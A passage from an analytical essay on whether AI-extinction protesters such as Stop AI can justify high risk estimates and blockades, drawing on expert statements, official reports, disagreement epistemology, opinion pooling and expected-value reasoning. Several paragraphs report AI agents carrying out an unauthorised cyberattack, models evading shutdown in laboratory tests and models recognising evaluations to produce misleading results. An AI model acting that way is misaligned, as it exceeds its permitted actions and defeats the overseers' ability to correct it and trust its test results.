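Even the July letter had the endorsement of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who sign a letter their company supports are not speaking against its interest or taking much of a risk with their careers.

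But the charge of hype fits some warnings better than others. Amodei's September essay was more specific than the joint statements. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing ability to build better AI, and an unauthorised cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People will be able to check that forecast against events, but it describes a disaster far short of extinction, and the incident he used to support it was a rival's failure.

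Warnings are more convincing when the people giving them make a sacrifice. In September Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models, which is expensive for companies in a race. Both were also said to be working on more powerful models. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, gave up more. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested, or become fully his. That is hard to explain as marketing. His sacrifice shows that he believes what he says, but he could still be wrong.

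Leahy treats companies' statements differently depending on their content. He cites the executives' signatures on the 2023 statement as expert backing, but when Democracy Now! asked him about Anthropic's rating of the risk from its models, which had risen from "very low" to "low", he called such ratings marketing. This can be defended on the grounds that reassurance helps a company sell its products, so it deserves less trust than a warning. But that defence works only if warnings don't also help the company, which the critics dispute.

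Suppose someone has a 5% credence that AI will cause a catastrophe, and thinks executives would be twice as likely to issue such warnings if the danger were real as if it weren't. Hearing the warnings should raise her credence to about 9.5%. To reach 99% on this evidence alone, she would have to think the warnings nearly 1,900 times as likely if the danger were real, but she can't think that if she accepts that executives sometimes exaggerate.

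### The official assessments

The nearest thing to an IPCC report on AI is the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Thirty nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a representative to advise on it. Bengio chaired the group of about 100 experts who contributed, and they had full discretion over the content. Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the report doesn't need governments' approval, so a protester can't quote it as something her own government agreed to.

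The 2025 edition reported that experts disagree on the question that matters most to Stop AI. Some thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The report gave no probability of its own.

The 2026 edition, published in February, described loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to cause this, though they were improving at relevant skills such as working on their own. The attack on Hugging Face five months later casts some doubt on that conclusion, although losing control of some agents for a time is not the lasting loss in that description.

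The United Nations now has a panel too. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and its 40 members released their first findings on 1 July 2026. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is blunt about loss of control:

- Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking.
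- In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
- Leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results, so safety evaluations may miss dangerous behaviour.
- The risk of losing control grows as people give AI agents more independence, and current oversight can't manage it adequately.

The panel concluded that the gap between what AI can do and people's ability to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". This is the strongest official support an AI protester has. But the panel did not conclude that catastrophe will happen, and it gave no probability of catastrophe or extinction. Only a small part of its report is about loss of control. The report also covers jobs, health, deepfakes, neglected languages and the safety of children.

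The members also qualified their agreement, describing the report as a broad consensus in which nobody had to endorse every point and stating that it does not represent the views of the United Nations. They listed subjects on which they could not yet draw confident conclusions, including how far AI helps people to make biological weapons. Loss of control isn't on the list, but the list gives only examples, so the omission doesn't show that they consider the matter settled. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026) announcement.

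In that announcement Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement, like Stop AI's appeal to the lack of a proof, doesn't support a figure of 99%. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, called the risks to "our species" too high, but this was her own view and went beyond the panel's joint findings.

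Bengio's name appears in many of the sources that protesters rely on. He signed the 2023 and 2025 statements, co-wrote the September paper, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the Safety Report several times. None of this is improper, and he is among the most cited scientists alive, but anyone who treats the five documents as independent confirmations is partly counting the same judgement more than once.

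The panel also described a dilemma that helps the protesters' case more than any of its findings do. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to act on it. Anyone who accepts this has a reason not to wait for the kind of scientific consensus that climate protesters can cite. But this is a reason for governments to act on incomplete evidence, and it doesn't settle whether a private citizen may break the law on such evidence.

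### Does AI lack the agreement that climate has?

People who worry about AI have argued about whether they can copy the tactics of climate protest. Those against point out that experts widely agree that more carbon dioxide is harmful, but not that AI will cause human extinction. Those in favour reply that people can want to halt AI development without believing it will cause extinction, because AI could cause other catastrophes. They also cite a 2021 survey of 44 AI risk researchers, who gave much higher estimates of the risk than AI researchers in general.

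The survey is weak support because safety researchers are a self-selected group. The comparison with other catastrophes is a better argument, since experts don't agree that climate change will cause extinction either, and most would accept that AI can do serious harm.

Climate scientists agree that policy should cut emissions, since any cut helps somewhat. But AI researchers are divided over whether development should go faster or slower, and the employees who signed the July letter agreed only that people should be able to slow it down. An AI protester who demands a halt therefore can't cite an expert consensus for it, even if she drops the claim about extinction.

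### What Russell endorsed

Stuart Russell went further than any signatory in supporting a blockader by testifying for Kaufmyn's defence. According to IBTimes UK, he argued that developing increasingly capable AI should require rigorous safety guarantees and said that Kaufmyn "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished". IBTimes UK also cautioned that researchers who share her position do not necessarily endorse her tactics.

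That caution seems right. In the remarks the article reports, Russell praised Kaufmyn's courage and supported strict conditions on the companies. He did not put extinction at 99%, call for a permanent ban, or claim that padlocking OpenAI's door was necessary or made anyone safer. He came closest to defending the blockade when he argued that it was more unreasonable to let private companies keep creating substantial risks for their own gain. But that comparison doesn't imply that her blockade was reasonable.

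## Should a protester lower her estimate when informed people disagree?

In the 2023 debate study, the worried group and the sceptics barely changed their estimates over two months of discussion. Whether they should have changed them more is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief.

Philosophers usually discuss this question in terms of an *epistemic peer*, someone about as well informed as oneself and as good at judging the question. On a *conciliatory view*, a person who learns that an epistemic peer disagrees should move her credence toward the peer's, while on a *steadfast view* she may sometimes keep it unchanged. The two camps disagree less than these labels suggest, and most of the views below would require a protester with a very high estimate of extinction risk to lower it.

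### Splitting the bill

The best-known example comes from Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Five friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally and add a 20% tip. One calculates in her head that each owes $43, while another gets $45. The two have often done this before, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is especially tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks the first friend should clearly become less confident in $43. He also thinks, though he finds this a little less obvious, that she should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

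Pointing out that her own reasoning still seems right doesn't help her, because she knew before she started that it would seem right whether or not she made a mistake. Christensen concludes that she has to leave out the disputed reasoning when she asks which of them went wrong. For example, she may discount her friend's answer of $43 because he is drunk, but not because her own calculation gave a different number.

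If the friend had said $450 each, more than the whole bill, she could safely ignore him. Checking an answer against common sense is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and he evidently would not have done that check.

Neither side of the AI dispute can put much trust in its feeling that the other's number is crazy. A sceptic may dismiss 99% as a $450 answer, and a protester may do the same with 0.4%. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) considers two friends who each think the other's answer is insane. If they have had such clashes before and each has been wrong about half the time, they are equally likely to be right this time. Nobody has a record of settled disputes about human extinction that would show which side's feeling to trust.

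Elga defends the *equal weight view*, on which a person should give a peer's opinion the same weight as her own. In his main argument, two friends watch a long series of close horse races and start out thinking they are equally good judges. Suppose one of them is entitled to be 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree about the winner. After many disagreements, she could conclude that her friend had made most of the mistakes and that she was the better judge, without learning the result of a single race. That is absurd, so she was never entitled to the 70%. Protesters and sceptics who have argued for years make a similar mistake if they count each argument as another error by the other side.

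### Does it matter who read the evidence correctly?

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence both people started from. He imagines two people who study the same evidence and reach credences of 80% and 20%, when the evidence supports 20%. The equal weight view moves both to 50%, so the person who judged correctly has to move as far as the one who didn't. And if the evidence supports only 30%, but one person misreads it as supporting 70% and the other 90%, the view can count both as reasonable once they settle on 80%.

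On Kelly's own *total evidence view*, what someone should believe depends on both the original evidence and how other people judged it. In his example, a mathematician finds a correct proof and shows it to her colleagues one by one, and each independently declares it unsound. Their rejections should make her less confident even though they are wrong, and the first should lower her confidence at least slightly. But a proof is such strong evidence that one colleague's mistake shouldn't lower her confidence to 50%.

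Kelly also thinks that other people's opinions should count for much more when the original evidence is weak. The case for extinction is a chain of disputed steps about a kind of system that doesn't exist yet, which is a long way from a proof like the mathematician's. So a protester who accepts the total evidence view should still move her estimate a good deal, and so should a sceptic. She may not need to move all the way to the middle if she has read the evidence better, but she can't tell from her own point of view whether she has.

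Some philosophers are more willing to keep their beliefs when informed people disagree. Peter van Inwagen, whom Christensen quotes, noticed that people he considered at least as able as himself rejected his political and philosophical beliefs. He was inclined to think he must have "some sort of incommunicable insight" that they lacked. Christensen answers that van Inwagen's only evidence for this insight is the disagreement itself, and that his opponents could claim an insight on the same grounds.

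A subtler steadfast argument is that nobody can treat herself as a measuring instrument with a known error rate, because she has to use her own judgement even to decide how reliable the other person is. If he seems to her to be wrong now, that is part of his record as she sees it. She does have to rely on her own judgement, but she can use it to recognise that it sometimes fails, as people do when they ask a friend to check a sum.

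### What the new estimate would be

Suppose a protester who puts the chance of extinction at 60% meets a peer who puts it at 5%, and decides to give both estimates equal weight. The obvious method is to average them, which gives 32.5%. Kelly illustrates the equal weight view with averaging: an agnostic with a 50% credence in God and an atheist with 10% would both move to 30%. But Elga cautions that his view does not in general amount to simple averaging, and there are other ways to treat two people equally.

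One alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't.

1. A 60% chance means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. A 5% chance means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053.
2. Multiplying the two gives about 0.079.
3. The square root of that is about 0.28, which is the pooled odds.
4. Dividing 0.28 by 1.28 turns the odds back into a probability of about 22%.

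A third peer might join them with an estimate of 0.4%, roughly the median superforecaster estimate in the 2022 tournament. With three people, the method uses a cube root instead of a square root.

| Estimates | Average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 5% | 32.5% | 22% |
| 60%, 5% and 0.4% | 22% | 6% |
| 99% and 5% | 52% | 70% |

The same three people, while treating each other equally, can therefore end up at 22% or 6%, because the methods respond differently to extreme numbers. One high estimate keeps an average from falling far. If one of three people says 60%, the average is at least 20%, even if the others think extinction is impossible.

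The geometric mean of the odds gives much more influence to whoever is most certain. If the third person said 0.0004% instead of 0.4%, the ordinary average would hardly change, but the geometric mean would give less than 1%. Yet it is hard to imagine what evidence about AI could distinguish those two figures. Similarly, someone who claims 99.99% instead of 99% would pull a peer at 5% up to about 96%, so people can gain influence by overstating their confidence.

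The better method depends on why people disagree. Averaging makes sense if the protester thinks that either she or her peer has roughly the right picture of AI, and she has no idea which. She then gives 50% credence to a picture on which the risk is 60% and 50% to one on which it is 5%, for an average of 32.5%. Pooling the odds makes more sense if both figures are imperfect estimates from the same evidence, with errors that multiply from step to step, as they can in Carlsmith's six-step argument.

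Pooling the odds also has a technical advantage. If the protester and her peer both learn something that doubles their odds, they get the same answer whether they pool before or after taking it into account. If they average their probabilities instead, they get 49% by averaging before and 42% by averaging after.

No argument settles which method is right for extinction estimates, but the protester should choose one before she sees its result. Under either method, meeting one peer whose estimate is 5% lowers her own from 60% to about half that or less.

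### Who counts as a peer?

These calculations assume that the protester accepts the other people as peers, but Elga's theory gives her a possible reason not to. He counts someone as her peer on a question only if, before thinking it through, she would expect the two of them to be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagreed, so being intelligent and well informed isn't enough.

Elga illustrates this with Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed connected questions, such as whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of them. So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to get it wrong, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to move halfway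 towards Beth's view. Elga argues that Ann can't also set aside all the connected questions, because she would lose so much of her outlook that she would have no definite opinion of Beth's judgement.

Disagreements about extinction similarly extend to related questions. A protester and a sceptic are likely to differ over whether AI systems will develop goals of their own, how fast they will improve and whether governments will react in time. The protester can therefore say that the sceptic isn't her peer.

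But the sceptic can say the same about her, and the reasoning protects any set of opinions, however foolish, as long as it is large enough. The further someone's views are from hers, the less she has to listen. Elga responds to the objection that this is an "ostrich-like policy" by saying that people should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind. He adds that few people agree with their own camp about everything, so most will know near-peers who differ from them on a few points, and will have to defer to those near-peers more than they usually do. This answer is fair for someone with varied acquaintances, but weaker for a protester whose friends all come from the same movement.

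The AI dispute also doesn't run as deep as the one between Ann and Beth. Both groups in the debate study expected powerful AI this century, and nobody in it favoured extinction. Elga accepts that people who share much of their outlook may well be peers on the few linked questions that divide them, and must then give each other's views significant weight. If the two groups had given equal weight to their starting medians, 25% and 0.1%, they would have ended at about 13% by averaging or about 2% by pooling the odds. Neither group came close to either figure, so at least one of them, and probably both, moved too little.

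A protester can still discount some sceptics if her reasons don't depend on her own estimate. She may give less weight to the experts in Field's survey who didn't know the basic arguments, because she would do the same on any other subject. But she has to apply the same standard to her allies, and give less weight to a high estimate from someone who has never read a serious sceptic.

### Choosing between experts

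Most protesters aren't experts, so a protester is seldom the epistemic peer of the AI researchers who reject her estimate. If all AI researchers rejected it, she should defer to them, but Hinton and LeCun contradict each other about the risk.

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably decide which of two rival experts to believe. He compares the layperson to a juror hearing two eyewitnesses who contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime but may be able to find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman suggests that a layperson can similarly look at the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

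She probably can't judge the technical parts of the arguments about AI, but she can notice whether each side answers the other's objections. LeCun's blunt dismissal of the danger doesn't answer any objections, and neither does Stop AI's demand for a proof that superintelligence would be safe. This test is better at exposing bad arguments than at choosing between good ones, and it can favour whoever is quicker in debate.

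The median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10%, which suggests a real but modest risk. Goldman warns against just counting expert opinions, because experts who would follow a leader whether or not he was right add no evidence beyond his opinion. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. Their disagreement matters here because many researchers who worry about extinction may have adopted the view from a few famous colleagues. If they checked the arguments for themselves before agreeing, their agreement is still some evidence. Kelly argues that a consensus is strong evidence only to the extent that people reached it independently. So twenty members of a protest group who learned an argument from the same organiser do not provide twenty independent confirmations of it.

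Credentials don't help her much in deciding whom to trust, since there are Turing Award winners on both sides and the award isn't given for skill at forecasting disasters. Interests could bias people either way, because companies may gain from both warnings and reassurance, and safety researchers' careers depend on people taking the danger seriously.

A track record would be the best guide to whom she should trust, because a layperson can check one without understanding the field. Anyone can see whether an eclipse arrives on the day an astronomer predicted. No one has such a record on extinction, and both the superforecasters and Hinton have made bad mistakes about AI progress.

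Someone who works through this list will find good reason to take the danger seriously, but no reason to put it at 99% and no precise figure. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and doubts that laypeople can reliably reach a better justified judgement by assessing rival experts. It also criticises the alternative of laypeople settling the question for themselves, since experts' training gives them a significant advantage. If its argument is right, the protester should remain uncertain rather than fall back on her own reading of the arguments.

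### Objections to giving way

The most common worry about conciliation is that clever people disagree about almost everything in politics, religion and ethics, so anyone who gave way to all of them would have no firm opinions on these subjects. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness and answers it with his point about Ann and Beth.

Christensen's answer seems better, because it doesn't let people choose which critics count. He argues that well-informed people seldom disagree about arithmetic or most of science. They disagree where the evidence is poor or where people are bad at judging it, and they ought to be less sure about those subjects. A protester who lowers her estimate also still has a view. If she goes from 60% to 22%, she still thinks that AI has more than a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, and could say so with conviction.

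Others object that the conciliatory view refutes itself. The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that well-informed philosophers reject the equal weight view, so its supporters should lose confidence in it if they follow their own advice. Christensen accepted this about his own article, writing that if half of his equally able readers remained unconvinced, and he had no independent reason to blame them for it, he should become less confident of its conclusions.

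Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, agrees that a fully conciliatory view gives incoherent advice when the dispute is about disagreement itself. He thinks people should move toward the opposing view on many other subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. This exemption looks like special pleading, though a rule for settling disputes may need some protection from them.

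A protester doesn't need to resolve this puzzle. If she is only half convinced of the equal weight view, she has a reason to lower her estimate part of the way, and Kelly, one of the view's main critics, would also want her to lower it. To stay at 60%, she would need to be confident of a strongly steadfast view, which philosophers also dispute.

The third objection is that inquiry needs dissenters. If every researcher had adopted the average opinion, nobody would have spent years on unpopular ideas, including the neural networks on which modern AI depends. Christensen concedes that some inquiries may go best when people are irrationally confident in their favourite hypotheses, but he denies that this makes their confidence rational. An overconfident researcher may be useful to science without judging her own chances well.

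Stubbornness also hinders inquiry. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* uses the example of two palaeontologists, Jack and Jill. If Jack can easily dismiss Jill's opinion, her disagreement gives him no reason to re-examine his position, look for more evidence or improve his methods.

People can keep most of the benefits of dissent by separating what they think from what they argue. A protester who lowers her estimate can still present the strongest case that extinction is likely, just as a lawyer can make the best case for a client without being certain that he is innocent. She should also tell people what her estimate was before she heard from anyone else, because if everyone reported only the pooled figure, later listeners would mistake one shared opinion for many separate ones. The IPCC's advice that authors write down their own estimates before a discussion serves a similar purpose. The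 protester should therefore contribute her first estimate to the debate but act on the one she reaches after taking other people's views into account.

### From belief to action

She might argue that reasonable people can differ, and so refuse to use the lower figure. Kelly is inclined to think that two people can share the same evidence, hold slightly different credences and both be perfectly reasonable. If so, the protester could accept that the experts who say 5% are reasonable and still act on her own 60%.

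Christensen tests this idea with two doctors who have examined the same patient. One is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is only 35% confident in it. He thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to tell her colleague that his opinion is as well supported as hers, but that she will order the treatment anyway because she happens to hold hers. A protester whose blockade burdens other people is in a similar position, although the burden is far smaller than excruciating pain. If she admits that 5% is as well supported as 60%, she needs a better reason to act on 60% than that it is her own estimate. In an interview with 3:16, Christensen said he had changed his mind and now thinks conciliation is largely a separate issue from whether evidence supports only one credence.

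Disagreement bears on her tactics as well as her forecast. Many people who share her fear of AI, including the members of PauseAI, reject blockades. She can't use Elga's point about connected questions to dismiss them, because they agree with her about most of those questions. By his standard they are much better candidates for peers than the sceptics, so their doubts should reduce her confidence that a blockade helps. This is true even if she is entitled to ignore every sceptic about extinction.

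A person who lowers her estimate may still have reason to act. If the two doctors talk it over and each comes to think the two diagnoses equally likely, they still have to treat the patient. People leave buildings when fire alarms go off, even though most alarms are false. Whether a pooled estimate such as 6% or 22% could support disruption depends on the probability, the size of the harm, and what the disruption would achieve.

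A firm belief also doesn't give anyone permission to act on it. Another of Christensen's doctors has just worked out a dosage when she learns that someone has given her a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such calculations. Even if she is in the other 1%, she must have a colleague check the dosage before she gives the patient the prescription, because she can't reasonably be confident enough to risk the patient's health. But even a doctor with a clear head and an undisputed diagnosis may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, because being right about the illness doesn't give her authority over the patient. Similarly, a protester might be fully entitled to a high estimate and still lack the right to impose burdens on people who never agreed to bear them.

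Stephen Napier, a philosopher who writes about bioethics, argues that people deciding whether to harm or kill human beings should not act on beliefs open to serious doubt. A protester could apply this rule to the AI companies. Their belief that they can build superintelligence safely is at least as doubtful as her belief that they can't, and a mistake on their part could kill people, whereas blocking a doorway mostly makes an office lose some working hours. The rule would therefore restrict the companies more than her, which is a reason for somebody to restrain them but doesn't show that she has the authority to do it.

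## Does the case for disruption need a high estimate?

A protester who cuts her estimate from 60% to 5% after listening to sceptics may feel she has conceded little. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 5% chance that they all die means 400 million expected deaths. She might say that a blockade is worth a trespass charge if it reduces that danger even slightly.

This is easier to defend than Stop AI's position because she no longer needs to persuade anyone that the chance of catastrophe is 99%. But the argument still depends on the blockade having the effect she hopes for.

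### Counting expected lives

The argument uses *expected value*, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. The expected number of lives a protest saves is the number of people alive, times the estimate, times the share of the risk that the protest removes. Suppose that one sit-in removes a millionth of the risk:

- With an estimate of 60%, it saves 8 billion × 0.6 ÷ 1 million = 4,800 expected lives.
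- With an estimate of 5%, it saves 8 billion × 0.05 ÷ 1 million = 400 expected lives.

Four hundred lives is a great many to save by sitting in a doorway for an afternoon. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) cites a 2019 estimate that one charity prevented the death of a young child for every $3,710 it spent on malaria nets. At that price, saving 400 children would cost about $1.5 million. If the calculations are right, even someone with a fairly low estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe has a strong reason to join the sit-in.

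The millionth is an invented figure, and nobody knows how to measure the real one. If the sit-in removed only a billionth of the risk, the two results would be 4.8 lives and 0.4. A larger problem is that the sit-in might backfire, and these calculations leave out that possibility. The table includes a case where the sit-in has a 45% chance of removing a millionth of the risk and a 55% chance of adding the same amount.

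| Effect of the sit-in | Expected lives saved, 60% estimate | Expected lives saved, 5% estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to help | 4,800 | 400 |
| 55% likely to help, 45% likely to do equal harm | 480 | 40 |
| 45% likely to help, 55% likely to do equal harm | −480 | −40 |
| 45% likely to help, 55% likely to do half as much harm | 840 | 70 |

In every row, the two estimates lead to the same verdict. The sit-in is worth doing if it does more good than harm overall, and the estimate only affects how much good or harm it does. In the third row, the person who is more frightened of AI has the stronger reason not to take part.

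So a low estimate can be enough, but only for someone with good grounds to think the sit-in helps on balance. Lowering the chance that it helps from 55% to 45% reverses the conclusion, and few protesters could honestly claim to know that chance so precisely.

An act that looks plainly helpful may still do more harm than good. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety tool stops it, so nobody is alarmed enough to halt AI development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the tool and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let a city be destroyed. But if a working safety tool can turn out to be harmful in the long run, a protester can't assume that padlocking a door will help.

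### When the size of the estimate does matter

The table assumes that a backfiring protest adds a millionth of the existing *risk*. It might instead remove a millionth of the existing chance of *survival*, by spoiling one of the ways people would have avoided disaster. A backfire would then do less harm the higher the estimate of catastrophe. With an estimate of 99%, a successful sit-in saves 7,920 expected lives and a backfiring one loses 80, so it is worth trying even if it is 55% likely to backfire. With an estimate of 5%, success saves 400 and a backfire loses 7,600, so the same sit-in is clearly not worth trying. At those odds, it is worth trying only if the estimate is above 55%.

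This may be part of why Stop AI says that civil disobedience is worth trying if everyone is going to die. Someone who is nearly sure of catastrophe has little to lose by gambling. But her near certainty has to be justified, and the surveys and expert statements don't support it. A protester with a modest estimate can't use this reasoning, because she thinks humanity has a good chance of surviving, and the gamble could reduce that chance.

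Differences between low estimates can also matter if the protest causes harm that doesn't depend on the estimate. Suppose that advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and that the sit-in works by delaying all of these benefits for one hour. The delay would lead to about 114 deaths, which is fewer than the 400 lives the sit-in would be expected to save at a 5% estimate, but more than the 30 at the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Under these invented figures, a protester would need an estimate of at least about 1.4% to expect the sit-in to save lives overall.

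### Does this reasoning license anything?

Even if the sit-in is certain to push in the right direction, its chance of preventing extinction is tiny, at a millionth of 5%, or one in 20 million. If such a small chance can be decisive, almost anything seems permissible when the stakes are high enough. The calculation distinguishes sitting in a doorway from burning the building down only by their effects. By that reasoning, saving 400 expected lives would outweigh the death of a security guard as well as the inconvenience of a blocked door.

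People can resist part of this by denying that expected value is all that matters in ethics. Most people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save several others, and a protester who agrees can use expected value to choose among permissible acts without letting it decide which acts are permissible. She then needs an argument other than expected value to show that blocking the door is permissible.

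The worry about tiny probabilities remains. It concerns a view philosophers call *fanaticism*, which holds that for any probability, however small, and any modest good, there is some good so large that the tiny chance of it is better than the modest good for certain. Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other researches a way of running human minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. It has perhaps one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of leading to infinitely many blissful lives, and otherwise achieves nothing. Expected value favours the research. Wilkinson admits that he finds this conclusion counterintuitive, but he argues that people should accept it because rejecting fanaticism has worse implications.

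The easiest way to see why is a story that Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell about a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems a good trade. He then offers a hundred years at a probability 0.1% lower, which also seems good, and so on. After 50,000 trades the ticket promises an unimaginably long life, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10<sup>21</sup>, and the person dies that night. Anyone who dislikes this ending must choose one of three positions:

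- **Reckless.** The last ticket really is better than the first, so it is right to give up a certain good for a minute chance of a vast one.
- **Timid.** At some point the dying person should refuse a trade, although the prize would grow enormously and the chance of winning it would fall only slightly.
- **Non-transitive.** Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

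An example from Beckstead and Thomas makes timidity seem less sensible than it first sounds. A machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, in which case it will save 1,000 lives. An engineer can alter it to save 10,000 lives instead, except that one time in a hundred when it is switched on, it will save only 999. This is clearly an improvement. She can repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller by one. After a thousand changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can imply that this machine is no better than the original, even though every change improved it.

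Timid theories also make distant events matter in odd ways. If the value of good lives has an upper limit, helping people on Earth could be almost worthless because things went very well in another galaxy long ago. Wilkinson adds that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer a risky option while she is unsure what happened in the ancient Indus Valley, even though she knows she would stop preferring it if she found out, whatever the answer was.

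The philosopher Bradley Monton accepted some drawbacks of this kind in 2019, when he argued for ignoring sufficiently small probabilities. As Wilkinson reports the argument, maximising expected value works out well over a very long run of choices, but a person lives only once and makes too few choices to count on the rare wins. Wilkinson replies that this argument works better for choices about one's own life than for moral ones. How the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so long shots that each person will probably lose can still do good overall when many people take them.

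A protester could use Wilkinson's reply, since she is one of many campaigners and some of their long shots may succeed. But wins and losses even out only if the gambles are largely independent. A thousand blockades based on the same mistaken theory of how protest works would not be independent, because they would all share the same error.

Ignoring small probabilities also raises the question of what to count as one gamble. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any chance below one in 10,000. By his rule, a protester should ignore a sit-in's effect on extinction even if her estimate is 99%, because a millionth of 99% is about one in a million. But a campaign of a thousand such sit-ins would have about one chance in a thousand, which the rule would have her count. Beckstead and Thomas raise the same difficulty about the devil's offers, since ten happy years can be described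 as one outcome or as many slightly different ones, each too unlikely to count. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the policy either brings back fanatical verdicts or gives people circular preferences.

Fanaticism also has problems. Kosonen describes in *Tiny probabilities of great value* how someone who accepts fanaticism and some other plausible principles can be led to pay $50 to keep a gamble they could have kept for free. She considers the debate inconclusive. Barrett points out in *In Defence of Moderation* that fanatics would in practice have to spend their time chasing tiny differences in the probability of infinite value.

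That last consequence is awkward for anyone who hopes that fanaticism will justify a blockade. Wilkinson's long shot was a future full of happy artificial minds, and some people expect advanced AI to create one. A fanatic who gives this a tiny probability might conclude that she should speed AI up, or she might reason that extinction would prevent such a future and that she should slow AI down. Her choice would depend on guesses about events billions of years away, and a survey of AI researchers would not help her make them.

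None of this makes it fanatical to worry about extinction itself. A 5% chance is as likely as rolling a particular number on a twenty-sided die, and people who dismiss risks of that size are often making a mistake. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. The tiny number in the protester's argument is how much her sit-in reduces the risk. Governments can reduce it by much more than a millionth, so they can act on a 5% estimate without relying on tiny probabilities.

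### Who has to show that the risk is acceptable?

A protester can avoid most of this arithmetic by objecting that the companies are exposing her and everyone else to a danger nobody agreed to. Whoever imposes a risk on others usually has to show that it is acceptable. So she only has to show that the danger isn't negligible, and doesn't have to prove that AI will kill everyone.

Cappelen and colleagues list four ways humanity could survive: AI never becomes extremely powerful because the science is too hard, people ban the research, powerful AI turns out to have goals that leave people alone, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 to the fourth power, or 6.25%. At 90% each it is one in 10,000, and at 10% each it is about 66%.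 They conclude that anyone who rules out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident in these ways of surviving.

Cappelen and colleagues' figures include not only extinction but also a drastic, lasting fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The figures also cover a few thousand years, so the danger is less urgent than if they applied to this century alone. Still, the method shifts the burden of proof. Sceptics often call the story of extinction speculative, and Cappelen and colleagues reply that the stories in which everything goes well may be speculative too.

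Regulators in some industries already put the burden on the operator. In the United States and Europe, a manufacturer has to show that any failure capable of destroying an airliner is extremely improbable, in practice about one in a billion for each hour of flight. When a risk is imposed on members of the public for the wider good of society, Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a yearly chance of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The extinction estimates can be roughly compared with these limits by spreading each estimate evenly over the years it covers.

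| Standard or estimate | Chance of death for one person per year |
|---|---|
| US goal for accidents affecting people who live beside a nuclear plant | About 1 in 2 million |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1 million |
| Superforecasters' median, 0.38% by 2100 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| British limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| A 5% estimate over 100 years | About 1 in 2,000 |

A 5% estimate is about five times the British limit. The superforecasters' median is within the limit, but about fifty times the level at which the regulator would stop asking for improvements. By this standard, the companies would have to show that they had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk, even on the sceptics' figure. The comparison also leaves out that everyone would die at once, which regulators treat as worse than the same number of scattered deaths.

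However, engineers calculate the chance of a failure from tests of components and records of past faults, while the extinction estimates are opinions that shift with the wording of the question. A nuclear regulator wouldn't close a plant because of a poll, but it would ask the operator for a detailed safety analysis before letting one open. An AI company that answers such a request with "nobody can calculate this" gives the protester a reason for concern.

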